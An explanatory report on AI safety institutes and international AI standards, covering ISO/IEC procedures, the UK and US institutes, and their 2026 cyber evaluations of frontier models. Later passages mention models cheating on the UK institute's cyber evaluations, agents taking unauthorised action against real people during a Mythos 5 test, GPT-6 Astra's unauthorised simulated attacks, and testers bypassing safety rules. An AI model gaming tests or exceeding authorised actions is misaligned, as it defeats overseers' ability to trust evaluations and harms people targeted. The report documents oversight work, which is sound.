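# AI safety institutes and international technical standards for AI

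## What technical standards and AI safety institutes are

A technical standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements, methods or definitions. Manufacturers, buyers and regulators use standards for things as different as paper sizes and medical devices, and standards bodies now write them for artificial intelligence. An AI safety institute is a government technical body that evaluates advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed within a year.

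ISO, the best-known standards body, dates from 1946 and covers almost every branch of industry. Its national delegations draft standards, comment on them and vote. AI safety institutes are small and new, and most of them deal only with the most capable AI models. The practical overlap between the two kinds of institution is in testing AI models, including which methods to use and who has to accept the results.

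### What counts as a standard

Engineers use the word "standard" more narrowly than everyday English does, where it can also mean an ethical norm or a house rule. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, formally defines it as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" for common and repeated use. A note to the entry adds that standards should rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience, which is a demanding condition for the testing of advanced AI, a field only a few years old.

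Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann, in an article for UNESCO, sorted standards by purpose into five types. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) applied their scheme to frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest capability of the day. Foundational and terminology standards supply a shared vocabulary. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC has published one that defines the field's key concepts. Process and management standards describe how an organisation should run its affairs. An AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which requires organisations to establish roles, risk processes and a cycle of improvement for each stage of AI development, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). An auditor who checks a company against this standard looks mainly at how the company manages its AI work and does not directly measure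 what a particular model can do.

Measurement standards set the reference points on which other tests depend. *Standards at a glance*, an introduction from the AI Standards Hub, a British programme on AI standardisation, gives the example of the National Physical Laboratory, which is defining measures to support AI performance and testing requirements. Product testing and performance standards set out repeatable test methods and sometimes the score a product must reach. The joint ISO/IEC committee has published work of this type on the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they keep working when conditions change.

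Interface and networking standards let different systems work together. An AI example is ITU-T Y.3061, an architecture for autonomous telecom networks. The types of standards overlap, however, and ITU discusses Y.3061 alongside management standards. Interface work also happens outside the standards bodies. For example, the Model Context Protocol, an open specification for connecting AI models to tools and data, began at a company.

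When Fort surveyed the field in 2024, standards bodies had concentrated on terminology and had begun to move towards process and management standards, mostly for AI in general and seldom for frontier models. Measurement and testing standards needed more work. The safety institutes spend most of their time on measurement and testing, which Fort treats as a single category for frontier AI because they overlap so heavily.

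### Who writes standards, and what consensus means

A handful of organisations account for most formal AI standards.

- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is an independent, non-governmental body in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies, one for each country.
- The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a similar membership of national committees for electrical and electronic technology, and it shares with ISO the AI subcommittee known as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.
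- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency, which companies and other organisations can join directly.
- CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and people usually write their names together when the subject is AI.
- ETSI is the European body for telecommunications standards and corresponds broadly to ITU.
- The Standards Association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is an independent body with global reach and no formal authorisation from governments.

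ISO develops standards through more than 250 active technical committees. National members nominate the experts. Participating members vote at each stage of a draft, while observing members can comment but not vote. A British engineer who wants a say in an AI standard would normally start at the British Standards Institution, the UK's member of ISO. According to the AI Standards Hub, the institution runs "mirror committees" that match the international ones, agree on a national position and supply the delegates for international meetings. Every national delegation has an equal vote on the joint AI subcommittee.

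ISO/IEC Guide 2, the source of the formal definition of a standard, treats consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest, after a process that has tried to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. A standard can therefore go ahead without unanimity, but the committee cannot simply ignore a delegation's objection. Under the rulebook that ISO/IEC (2026) issued in January, the first to apply a single set of procedures across both organisations, a draft goes through a series of stages from proposal to publication. Decisions can be appealed at three levels, from the subcommittee up to the technical management board.

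The procedure gives everyone a hearing, but how broad this agreement is in practice depends on who takes part. ISO points out that more than three quarters of its members come from developing countries and that consumer groups have their own channels into the work. But Fort describes standard-setting as largely industry-led, and notes that ISO and IEC take up whatever their members propose in response to a market need rather than setting their own agenda. Taking part is also expensive. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, a commentary from an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, stresses the time, resources and technical knowledge that an accredited standard requires. A large AI developer can lend an engineer to a committee for years more easily than a consumer organisation can.

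### How a voluntary document becomes binding

Standards are voluntary by default, but laws, contracts and regulators can require or encourage their use. A legislature can refer to a standard in a law. In the European Union, for example, companies that follow certain European standards are legally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. A buyer can include a standard in a contract. A hospital ordering diagnostic software, for instance, might require the supplier to hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. A regulator can also announce that it will accept conformity with a named standard as evidence of good practice.

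The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, and a WTO committee has set six principles for deciding which documents qualify. ISO/IEC list them as transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a "development dimension", which concerns the needs of poorer countries. A test method that a few rich governments agreed among themselves would have trouble meeting at least the openness and development principles, however good it was.

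Businesses tend to like the arrangement. ICC's *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, argues that governments which refer to standards avoid writing their own technical requirements, which can add costs and differ between countries. The argument has some weight for a product sold in dozens of countries. But the arrangement also means that a document from a largely industry-led committee can end up serving as legislation. Readers may have to buy that document, since ISO and IEC fund their work partly by selling standards. Fort considers this a drawback if standards are seen as a public good, and adds that safety institutes do not depend on such income.

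### What an AI safety institute is

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives the fullest early description of these institutes. It concentrates on the British, American and Japanese institutes and identifies three shared features: each was a technical body inside government, had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy at large, and had no regulatory powers. Such an institute can test a model and publish or pass on its findings, but it can't fine the developer or forbid the model's release.

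AI safety institutes work on research, standards and cooperation. Research covers the testing of models and the science behind the tests. Standards, as Araujo and colleagues use the word, are guidelines and protocols meant to influence what companies and governments do. Cooperation covers dealings with other governments, companies and academic researchers. Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, are part of all three. The British institute's early evaluations, for instance, examined whether models could help with cyber-attacks, provide expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that might be used for harm, or act on their own in ways people would find hard to control. They also examined how easily users could get around the models' safeguards.

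Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing standards, which means identifying good practice and drafting guidance, from setting them, which means turning guidance into actionable and often enforceable rules. Most of what the institutes had produced by late 2024 was best-practice guidance. It might later contribute to a standard, but it did not meet the formal definition of one because no standards body had approved it. The British government had left formal standards work to the AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute, while the American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and explicitly aimed to influence international standards.

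Secrecy is part of the reason for giving the job to a government body. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, observe that only authorised government bodies may be able to run certain evaluations, particularly those involving national security. It is hard to imagine an international committee with delegates from dozens of countries and companies using open comment rounds to draft a detailed test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Variengien and Martinet also note that AI developers were already running their own evaluations, with no standard approach to quality or consistency.

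The lack of regulatory power is more contentious. Araujo and colleagues think it has helped the institutes by keeping them small, quick and out of the political fights that come with enforcement. But without that power, the institutes depend largely on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models. Critics worry that such a close relationship could compromise the institutes' judgement or weaken support for real regulation. Araujo and colleagues concede that a single agency with both technical staff and legal powers might write sounder rules.

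The European Union chose something close to that combination. Its AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, can demand information from developers and impose sanctions, and has an AI safety unit. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a briefing from a European think tank, concluded in 2024 that the office was not really a safety institute. More than a hundred days after the office's launch, its safety unit still had no head, whereas the British and American institutes had recruited well-known researchers in less time. This is evidence about slow recruitment more than about the office's design, and Araujo and colleagues consider the office's role equivalent to a safety institute's in many respects.

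### From the British taskforce to the Seoul summit

AI safety institutes began in Britain. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to build state expertise on the most advanced models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month. The table lists the early bodies as Araujo and colleagues and the Centre for Future Generations recorded them in autumn 2024.

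| Jurisdiction | Body | Start | Home | Known funding, autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | April 2023 as a taskforce; November 2023 as an institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million, secured until 2030 |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | $10 million for 2024/25 |
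| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Funding announced April 2024 | No details yet | C$50 million over five years |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | 2022; safety institute from May 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$50 million set-up grant (2022) |
| European Union | AI Office | May 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million for set-up |
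| France | AI Evaluation Centre | July 2024 | Inria and the national metrology laboratory, LNE | Unclear |

The British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. The early institutes had unequal resources. Britain's headline funding figure in pounds was ten times America's in dollars, though it covered a longer period, and the American institute had about a dozen staff.

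Governments made their first promises about testing and standards at Bletchley, in two documents backed by different groups. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union backed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They promised to pursue evaluation metrics, safety testing tools and public-sector capability, but the declaration contains nothing on technical standards. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement of 2 November, does cover standards. It records an agreement among ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, without China. The governments in this smaller group planned to work towards shared testing methods and to "develop in due course shared standards in this area". They also accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after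 release, and said this work would take established international standards into account where possible.

The same ten countries and the EU met again in Seoul on 21 May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), their leaders said they intended to "promote the development and adoption of international standards" and make their technical methods interoperable. They also aimed to create an international network, which the institutes later formed. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again without China, agreed a broader statement, which appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They planned for their institutes to share best practices and evaluation datasets and to collaborate on safety testing guidelines, and they recognised that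 test methods must allow for different cultures and languages.

These promises are vague. At Bletchley, governments said they would develop shared standards. At Seoul, they said they would promote international standards and that their institutes would write guidelines. None of the texts mentions ISO, IEC or any other standards body, or explains how a guideline might become a standard or who would decide that it was ready. Summit declarations are seldom precise, and in 2024 hardly anyone could have drawn up a sensible division of labour. But the omission left standards bodies and safety institutes both working on AI testing, with no agreement on which work belonged to which.

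### Months and years

AI developers release new leading models within months of the old ones. Standards take far longer, although good figures are scarce. Enterprise Engagement Alliance's *Enterprise Engagement and ISO Standards eBook*, a business guide rather than a study, puts the average for an ISO standard at three years. At that pace, a standard proposed on the day of the Bletchley testing statement would be published in about November 2026, after several generations of the models it was meant for. Fort gives five years as the usual interval between revisions, though a committee can reopen a standard at any time.

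People with conflicting interests need time to read a draft, find its faults and settle their differences, so bureaucracy doesn't explain all of the delay. The authority of the finished document depends on this work. Araujo and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the institutes, accept that hasty standards could damage innovation or leave systems unable to work together. A contribution in ITU's *AI for Good* impact report, written from the standards side, also argues that rushed standards lose credibility, and that a problem like bias needs detailed definitions before anyone can check compliance.

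Some testing methods may also not be ready to standardise. In its 2024 plan for international work on AI standards, which Araujo and colleagues quote at length, NIST listed shared practices for testing and evaluation among the urgent topics. But it warned that some protocols might need further research first, including those for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A faster committee would not have solved this problem, because somebody has to run the tests, find out which ones give stable and meaningful results, and discard the rest. The institutes are well placed to do that work.

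A government test has no standing outside the government that ran it. Suppose the British institute tests a new model and finds that it gives little help to a would-be attacker. A regulator in Brazil has no duty to accept the finding and may not be able to see how the testers reached it. Brazilian experts had no chance to comment on the method, and there is no way to appeal the finding. Another institute might test the same model with different prompts and tools and get a different result, and there is no agreed rule for deciding which result to use. The Seoul leaders' group had no member from Africa or Latin America, whereas the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI includes Brazil, Egypt and India.

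Fort says standards should have both responsiveness, meaning they keep pace with the technology, and legitimacy, meaning a broad range of countries and interests trust them. It is difficult to achieve both through one procedure. Araujo and colleagues suggest combining the institutes' expertise with the wider representation of the international bodies, but admit this could slow the institutes down.

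## How the UK institute tests models without agreed standards

The UK institute puts responsiveness first. Its staff choose which models to test, design the tests themselves and can publish results within a week of a model's announcement. No standards body has approved their methods, and the institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model.

### An adviser without legal powers

The AI Security Institute says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Its annual budget is about eight times that of the US institute, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).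 In October 2026 the UK government promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis of the UK institute's American counterpart, noted that the UK institute has no regulatory powers and influences policy through advice and through partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList opinion piece, complained more than a year later that the government had still not introduced a bill, and proposed the institute as the future regulator. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security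 Institute* (2026) said the institute was treading "a delicate path" in October 2026 as calls for regulation grew louder.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do, and that the institute's staff were scientists who did not decide what counted as bias or discrimination. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, and closer work with defence scientists.

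Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change". This was largely true of its model testing, since its early evaluations had already covered cyber-attacks, dangerous science and loss of control. The change mattered more for subjects like bias, which the government now explicitly left to others. The institute still did some social research, including a study published in September 2025 on whether chatbots inform or misinform voters.

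In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* describes the wider reshuffle. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Departures would hurt this institute more than most public bodies, because much of its method depends on the experience of a few specialists. One of them, Jade Leung, stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

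### The April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model's hacking abilities so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, as Epoch AI recorded in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Most outsiders could not check, because Anthropic had not released the model to the public.

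Anthropic let the AI Security Institute test the model. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the institute had early access, and the institute later described its work as pre-deployment testing. Its published account doesn't give the terms, such as how long the testers had the model or whether Anthropic saw the findings first. The choice of model fitted the policy the institute described in 2024, which was to concentrate on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available.

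The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is the "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden item. Each challenge tests a particular skill in isolation. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

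A real attack on a company takes many such skills, used one after another across several machines, so the institute built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network and instructed it to attack. It had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

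Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. The averages are useful because a count of completions treats an attempt that fails at step 31 the same as one that fails at step 3.

Three completions in ten attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the model's underlying success rate. The result is strong evidence that the model can do the task, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it succeeds. A testing standard might have required a stated margin of error or more attempts, which would have used more computing. The token budget also affected the result, since performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens and the institute expected it to improve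 further beyond that.

The institute's simulated network had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the test did not penalize Mythos Preview for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks to which an attacker already had access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of technology that controls industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

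The institute had published all this by 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement. That day, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) cited it as independent support for Anthropic's claims. The institute's post gives the success rates, number of attempts, token budgets and main limitations, and a separate paper describes the simulated network in more detail. The post doesn't include the instructions to the model or full records of the attempts. Even with those, most readers could not have repeated the test, because they had no access to the model.

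The institute has kept its easier cyber challenges for years, but it has added harder ones as models improved, and the number of attempts and the token budgets vary between models. Stephenson Harwood is therefore only partly right to say that the institute has run the same cyber tests since 2023 and so could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms. The institute discloses the differences in testing in the notes to its charts, so a reader can allow for them with some effort, but nobody outside the institute had a say in which differences were acceptable.

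### Out of date in a month

The institute published new results on 13 May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anthropic had by then supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

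Two equally able versions, given ten attempts each, would quite often differ by three completions, so the rise from three to six is not conclusive evidence of improvement by itself. The success on Cooling Tower also suggests improvement, though again from only ten attempts. But the April finding that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower was no longer true by May of a model with the same name. A certificate issued in April would also have been out of date by then unless it applied to one exact version.

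The May post also estimates the general trend. The institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a separate set of short cyber challenges. Experts attempted more than a third of the tasks while being timed, and the institute relied on expert judgement for the rest. It then calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, that length was 16 minutes.

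In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, a figure the government publicised in December. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, which suggests that it was reasonably stable at the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either estimate predicted, and the institute did not know whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

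The test was becoming too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. To keep the test useful, the institute limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, a small fraction of the budget in the network simulations, and used simple supporting software. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate how long a task they could complete. It acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do.

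If a committee had agreed on this set of tasks in 2025, the tasks would have been nearly useless for testing the best models by the following spring. The institute didn't need a committee's agreement, so it could start building harder simulations with active defences straight away. It kept the low token limit so that results would remain comparable over time, as standard-setters typically want. Someone concerned with the worst a model can do would probably have preferred a higher limit. The institute made the decision internally and explained its reasons.

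### Shared software in place of a vote

The institute shares its methods with other testers mainly through software. In May 2024 it released Inspect, an open-source toolkit that anyone can use and modify. Evaluators can use it to give a model a multi-step task, repeat the test, score the results and keep a detailed log. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

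Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect and now builds all its new evaluations with Inspect. METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has also built its testing platform on it. Other government institutions use Inspect too, and more than 240 people have contributed to the code. These examples come from the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, and the institute has an interest in presenting its software as a success. Still, Apollo's decision to replace its own framework is fairly good evidence that Inspect is useful.

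The Engineering Playbook, which the institute released on 18 June 2026, covers the equipment and working methods around the tests in five parts. "Evaluate" covers the testing framework, and "Isolate" covers containing tests according to how dangerous they are. "Connect" covers the link to the companies' models, including cost control and records for later audit. "Run" describes the computers and data a researcher works with, and "Scale" explains how to host the largest models available for download. A single researcher can use one part, or a government can copy the whole design and end up "building their own AISI", as the institute puts it.

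An evaluator who adopts Inspect also adopts many of its conventions, such as how to record a model's steps. Once enough evaluators do this, they share a practice that nobody voted on. Someone who dislikes a convention can propose a change to the code or make a separate version. Unlike a national delegation at ISO, however, contributors cannot vote on what goes into the shared version or formally appeal a decision. But they also do not need a national body to nominate them, and they can improve the software immediately. The institute calls the Playbook a snapshot and intends to keep updating it.

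Shared software leaves some questions of method open, such as which prompts or token budget to use, so the institute also seeks agreement with other governments. In May 2026, for instance, Britain and Australia agreed to have their institutes work together on best practice in evaluation, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. In July the institute presented the Playbook to the Network, which Britain coordinates.

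### What early access makes possible

The best argument for the UK institute's approach is that it finds vulnerabilities in models before their release. Developers publish "system cards", documents that describe a model and its testing. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that the institute discovered. A committee could write a good general rule for testing safeguards, but someone would still have to find the vulnerabilities in a particular model in time for the developer to fix them.

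Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the institute in these terms in December 2025, when it published its first report on trends in advanced AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation, a roughly 40-fold improvement. The developers' work presumably accounts for much of this, so the figure doesn't measure the institute's contribution. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

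The institute's experience also helps it test models without agreed standards. By the end of 2025, it had studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Probably few delegates to a standards committee have tested as many models, and even fewer could use secret intelligence to design a test.

### Access by consent

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a leading model, for approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to the institute, although it had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a *Financial Times* report, noted that this was the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also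 reported that the company had withheld access. Anthropic had not explained its decision when ITPro published, and British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might keep new models from the institute, and that Anthropic had refused it access for the second time within a month. The institute's access depends on the developers' goodwill and also on the American government, which in June temporarily imposed export restrictions that in effect barred foreign users from two Anthropic models.

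The government replied that cooperation continued. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, and called the institute the best-funded of its kind in the world, LBC reported in *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. In 2024, some developers told researchers at the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work. The quality of its work gives companies a reason to return, but in its reply the government offered no remedy for cases where a company stops cooperating.

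Formal standards would not have solved this problem on their own, since Anthropic could have ignored a voluntary ISO standard on pre-release testing as easily as it bypassed the institute. The Centre for Future Generations thought binding rules in Britain might damage the institute's relations with developers, or might stop companies from backing out of voluntary promises. The second possibility deserves more weight after September 2026, because a good relationship had not secured access to Mythos 5.1. But a British law would probably have the most force over companies that wanted to sell the model in Britain.

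The need for developers' consent could also affect what the institute is willing to publish. A developer has no formal way to appeal a finding it dislikes, but the institute knows that the developer can refuse access to its next model. No public evidence connects Anthropic's refusal to any finding, and the institute has continued to publish unwelcome findings. On 28 September, for example, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

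### Who checks the testers

Outsiders cannot fully check the institute's work, partly because it keeps some material secret. The AI Security Institute reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the Canadian safety institute has defended "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions on biological weapons. Publishing the questions could help attackers. It could also spoil the test, because a developer might train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model would then score well without having the ability being tested.

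This is a good reason to withhold the questions, but not the terms of access or the number of attempts. A second government could check the secret material without publishing it. The UK and US institutes have tested several models together, including the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, though a joint test by two close partners is less independent than a test repeated separately.

The lack of any outside vote on the AI Security Institute's methods is harder to defend, though an early vote might have locked in bad ones. The institute has long described evaluation as a new science whose methods it routinely revises, for instance in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It has also been open about its difficulties, reporting in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which raises doubts about what some scores mean.

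That summer the institute disclosed a more serious incident, in which AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute published an incident report, changed its security arrangements and later examined why the model had behaved as it did. But the people who had designed the test also led the public account of what went wrong. An agreed standard for containing such tests would have given outsiders something to judge the institute against, although the committee writing it might well have failed to foresee the danger too.

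The institute's findings have considerable influence, although defenders can argue that they bind nobody, so a developer needs no right of appeal. The government stressed that the 2025 trends report was not meant to make policy recommendations, but according to its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the findings inform policy and feed into daily work with AI companies and security partners.

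By November 2026 the institute was advising the prime minister directly. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote that they believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the warning to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and called for an international agreement. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next meeting of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. If other governments adopt those proposals, developers and countries that had no part in writing them will have a much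 stronger claim to a vote.

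## The US institute inside a standards agency

The US institute has no legal powers either, but its staff work alongside people who write technical guidelines and sit on standards committees. It belongs to NIST, the part of the Commerce Department that keeps the country's reference measurements. An American who develops a good test can therefore start with colleagues in the same agency, while a British tester has to persuade a separate organisation to standardise it. But in 2026 the institute lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish, and the White House gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the deciding role in classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

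### A measurement agency that does not regulate

NIST does research, tests technology and publishes voluntary guidelines. It does not license AI models or fine their developers. NIST's *Super intelligence*, a 2017 web page since updated to use President Trump's preferred term for AI, lists testing, guidelines, standards and best practices as parts of one effort. Private bodies write most American standards, and NIST's experts sit on their committees alongside companies. The institute's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, fits this arrangement. Its staff help industry develop voluntary standards and leave the drafting and voting to others.

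The institute and the Information Technology Laboratory do most of NIST's work on AI. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the institute's aims, which include spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China and keeping American systems secure. The laboratory studies how to measure whether AI is trustworthy and wants the United States to "dominate in the AI technical standards arena". It is therefore mainly responsible for formal standards work. When the Commerce Department reorganised the institute in 2025, NIST (2025) said the institute would stay in the agency and collaborate regularly with the laboratory.

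The institute probably gets access to models more easily because it has no regulatory power. A developer can show NIST an unreleased model without giving evidence to an agency that might later fine it. In a letter included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, described the agency's experts as "a trusted resource" for American AI companies.

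The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which Transformer noted could conflict with the institute's concern for safety. NIST also takes political direction on the content of its guidance. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named the agency in more than 25 recommended actions. One was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's general guide to managing the risks of AI. A standards committee could have made the same cuts only if its members agreed to them.

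### Three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*, a 2025 news article, described the institute as part of a global effort to "create best practices for governments mitigating AI system risk". Near the end of Biden's term, the institute released draft guidelines on managing risks such as the use of AI to create biological weapons, and it was already aiming to influence international standards.

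On 3 June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This criticism did not fit the institute, which had published voluntary guidance and had no power to limit anyone. CAISI's new mandate included resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring "US dominance of international AI standards".

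The institute got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. According to NIST, CAISSI will "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and work with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". These two parts of the mandate have hardly changed since 2025, except that "SI" has replaced "AI".

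Dominance is an awkward goal in bodies that work by consensus. The United States has one vote on the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, the same as Egypt. It can still have far more influence than its vote suggests, because delegations that bring a draft, test results and several full-time experts tend to shape the discussion. NIST is well equipped to supply all three. But other delegations now have a reason to suspect that even a technically sound American draft serves a commercial purpose. European delegations have particular reason, because standards there support the kind of regulation that the institute has instructions to oppose.

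### Draft guidance on benchmarks and agents

Much of the institute's published guidance concerns how to test AI. The most relevant document for standards is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations. In these evaluations, software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers without a human judge. They are popular because they are cheap to repeat, but small differences in method can change the score.

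The draft recommends practices that support the validity, transparency and reproducibility of results. A test is valid if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Results are transparent if readers can find out how the testers arrived at a score, and reproducible if another team could repeat the work and get a similar one. Details such as the token budgets and numbers of attempts in the UK institute's hacking tests matter for both transparency and reproducibility. Validity is harder to secure, partly because AI systems can cheat. Both institutes have found cheating, in the US institute's case by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools.

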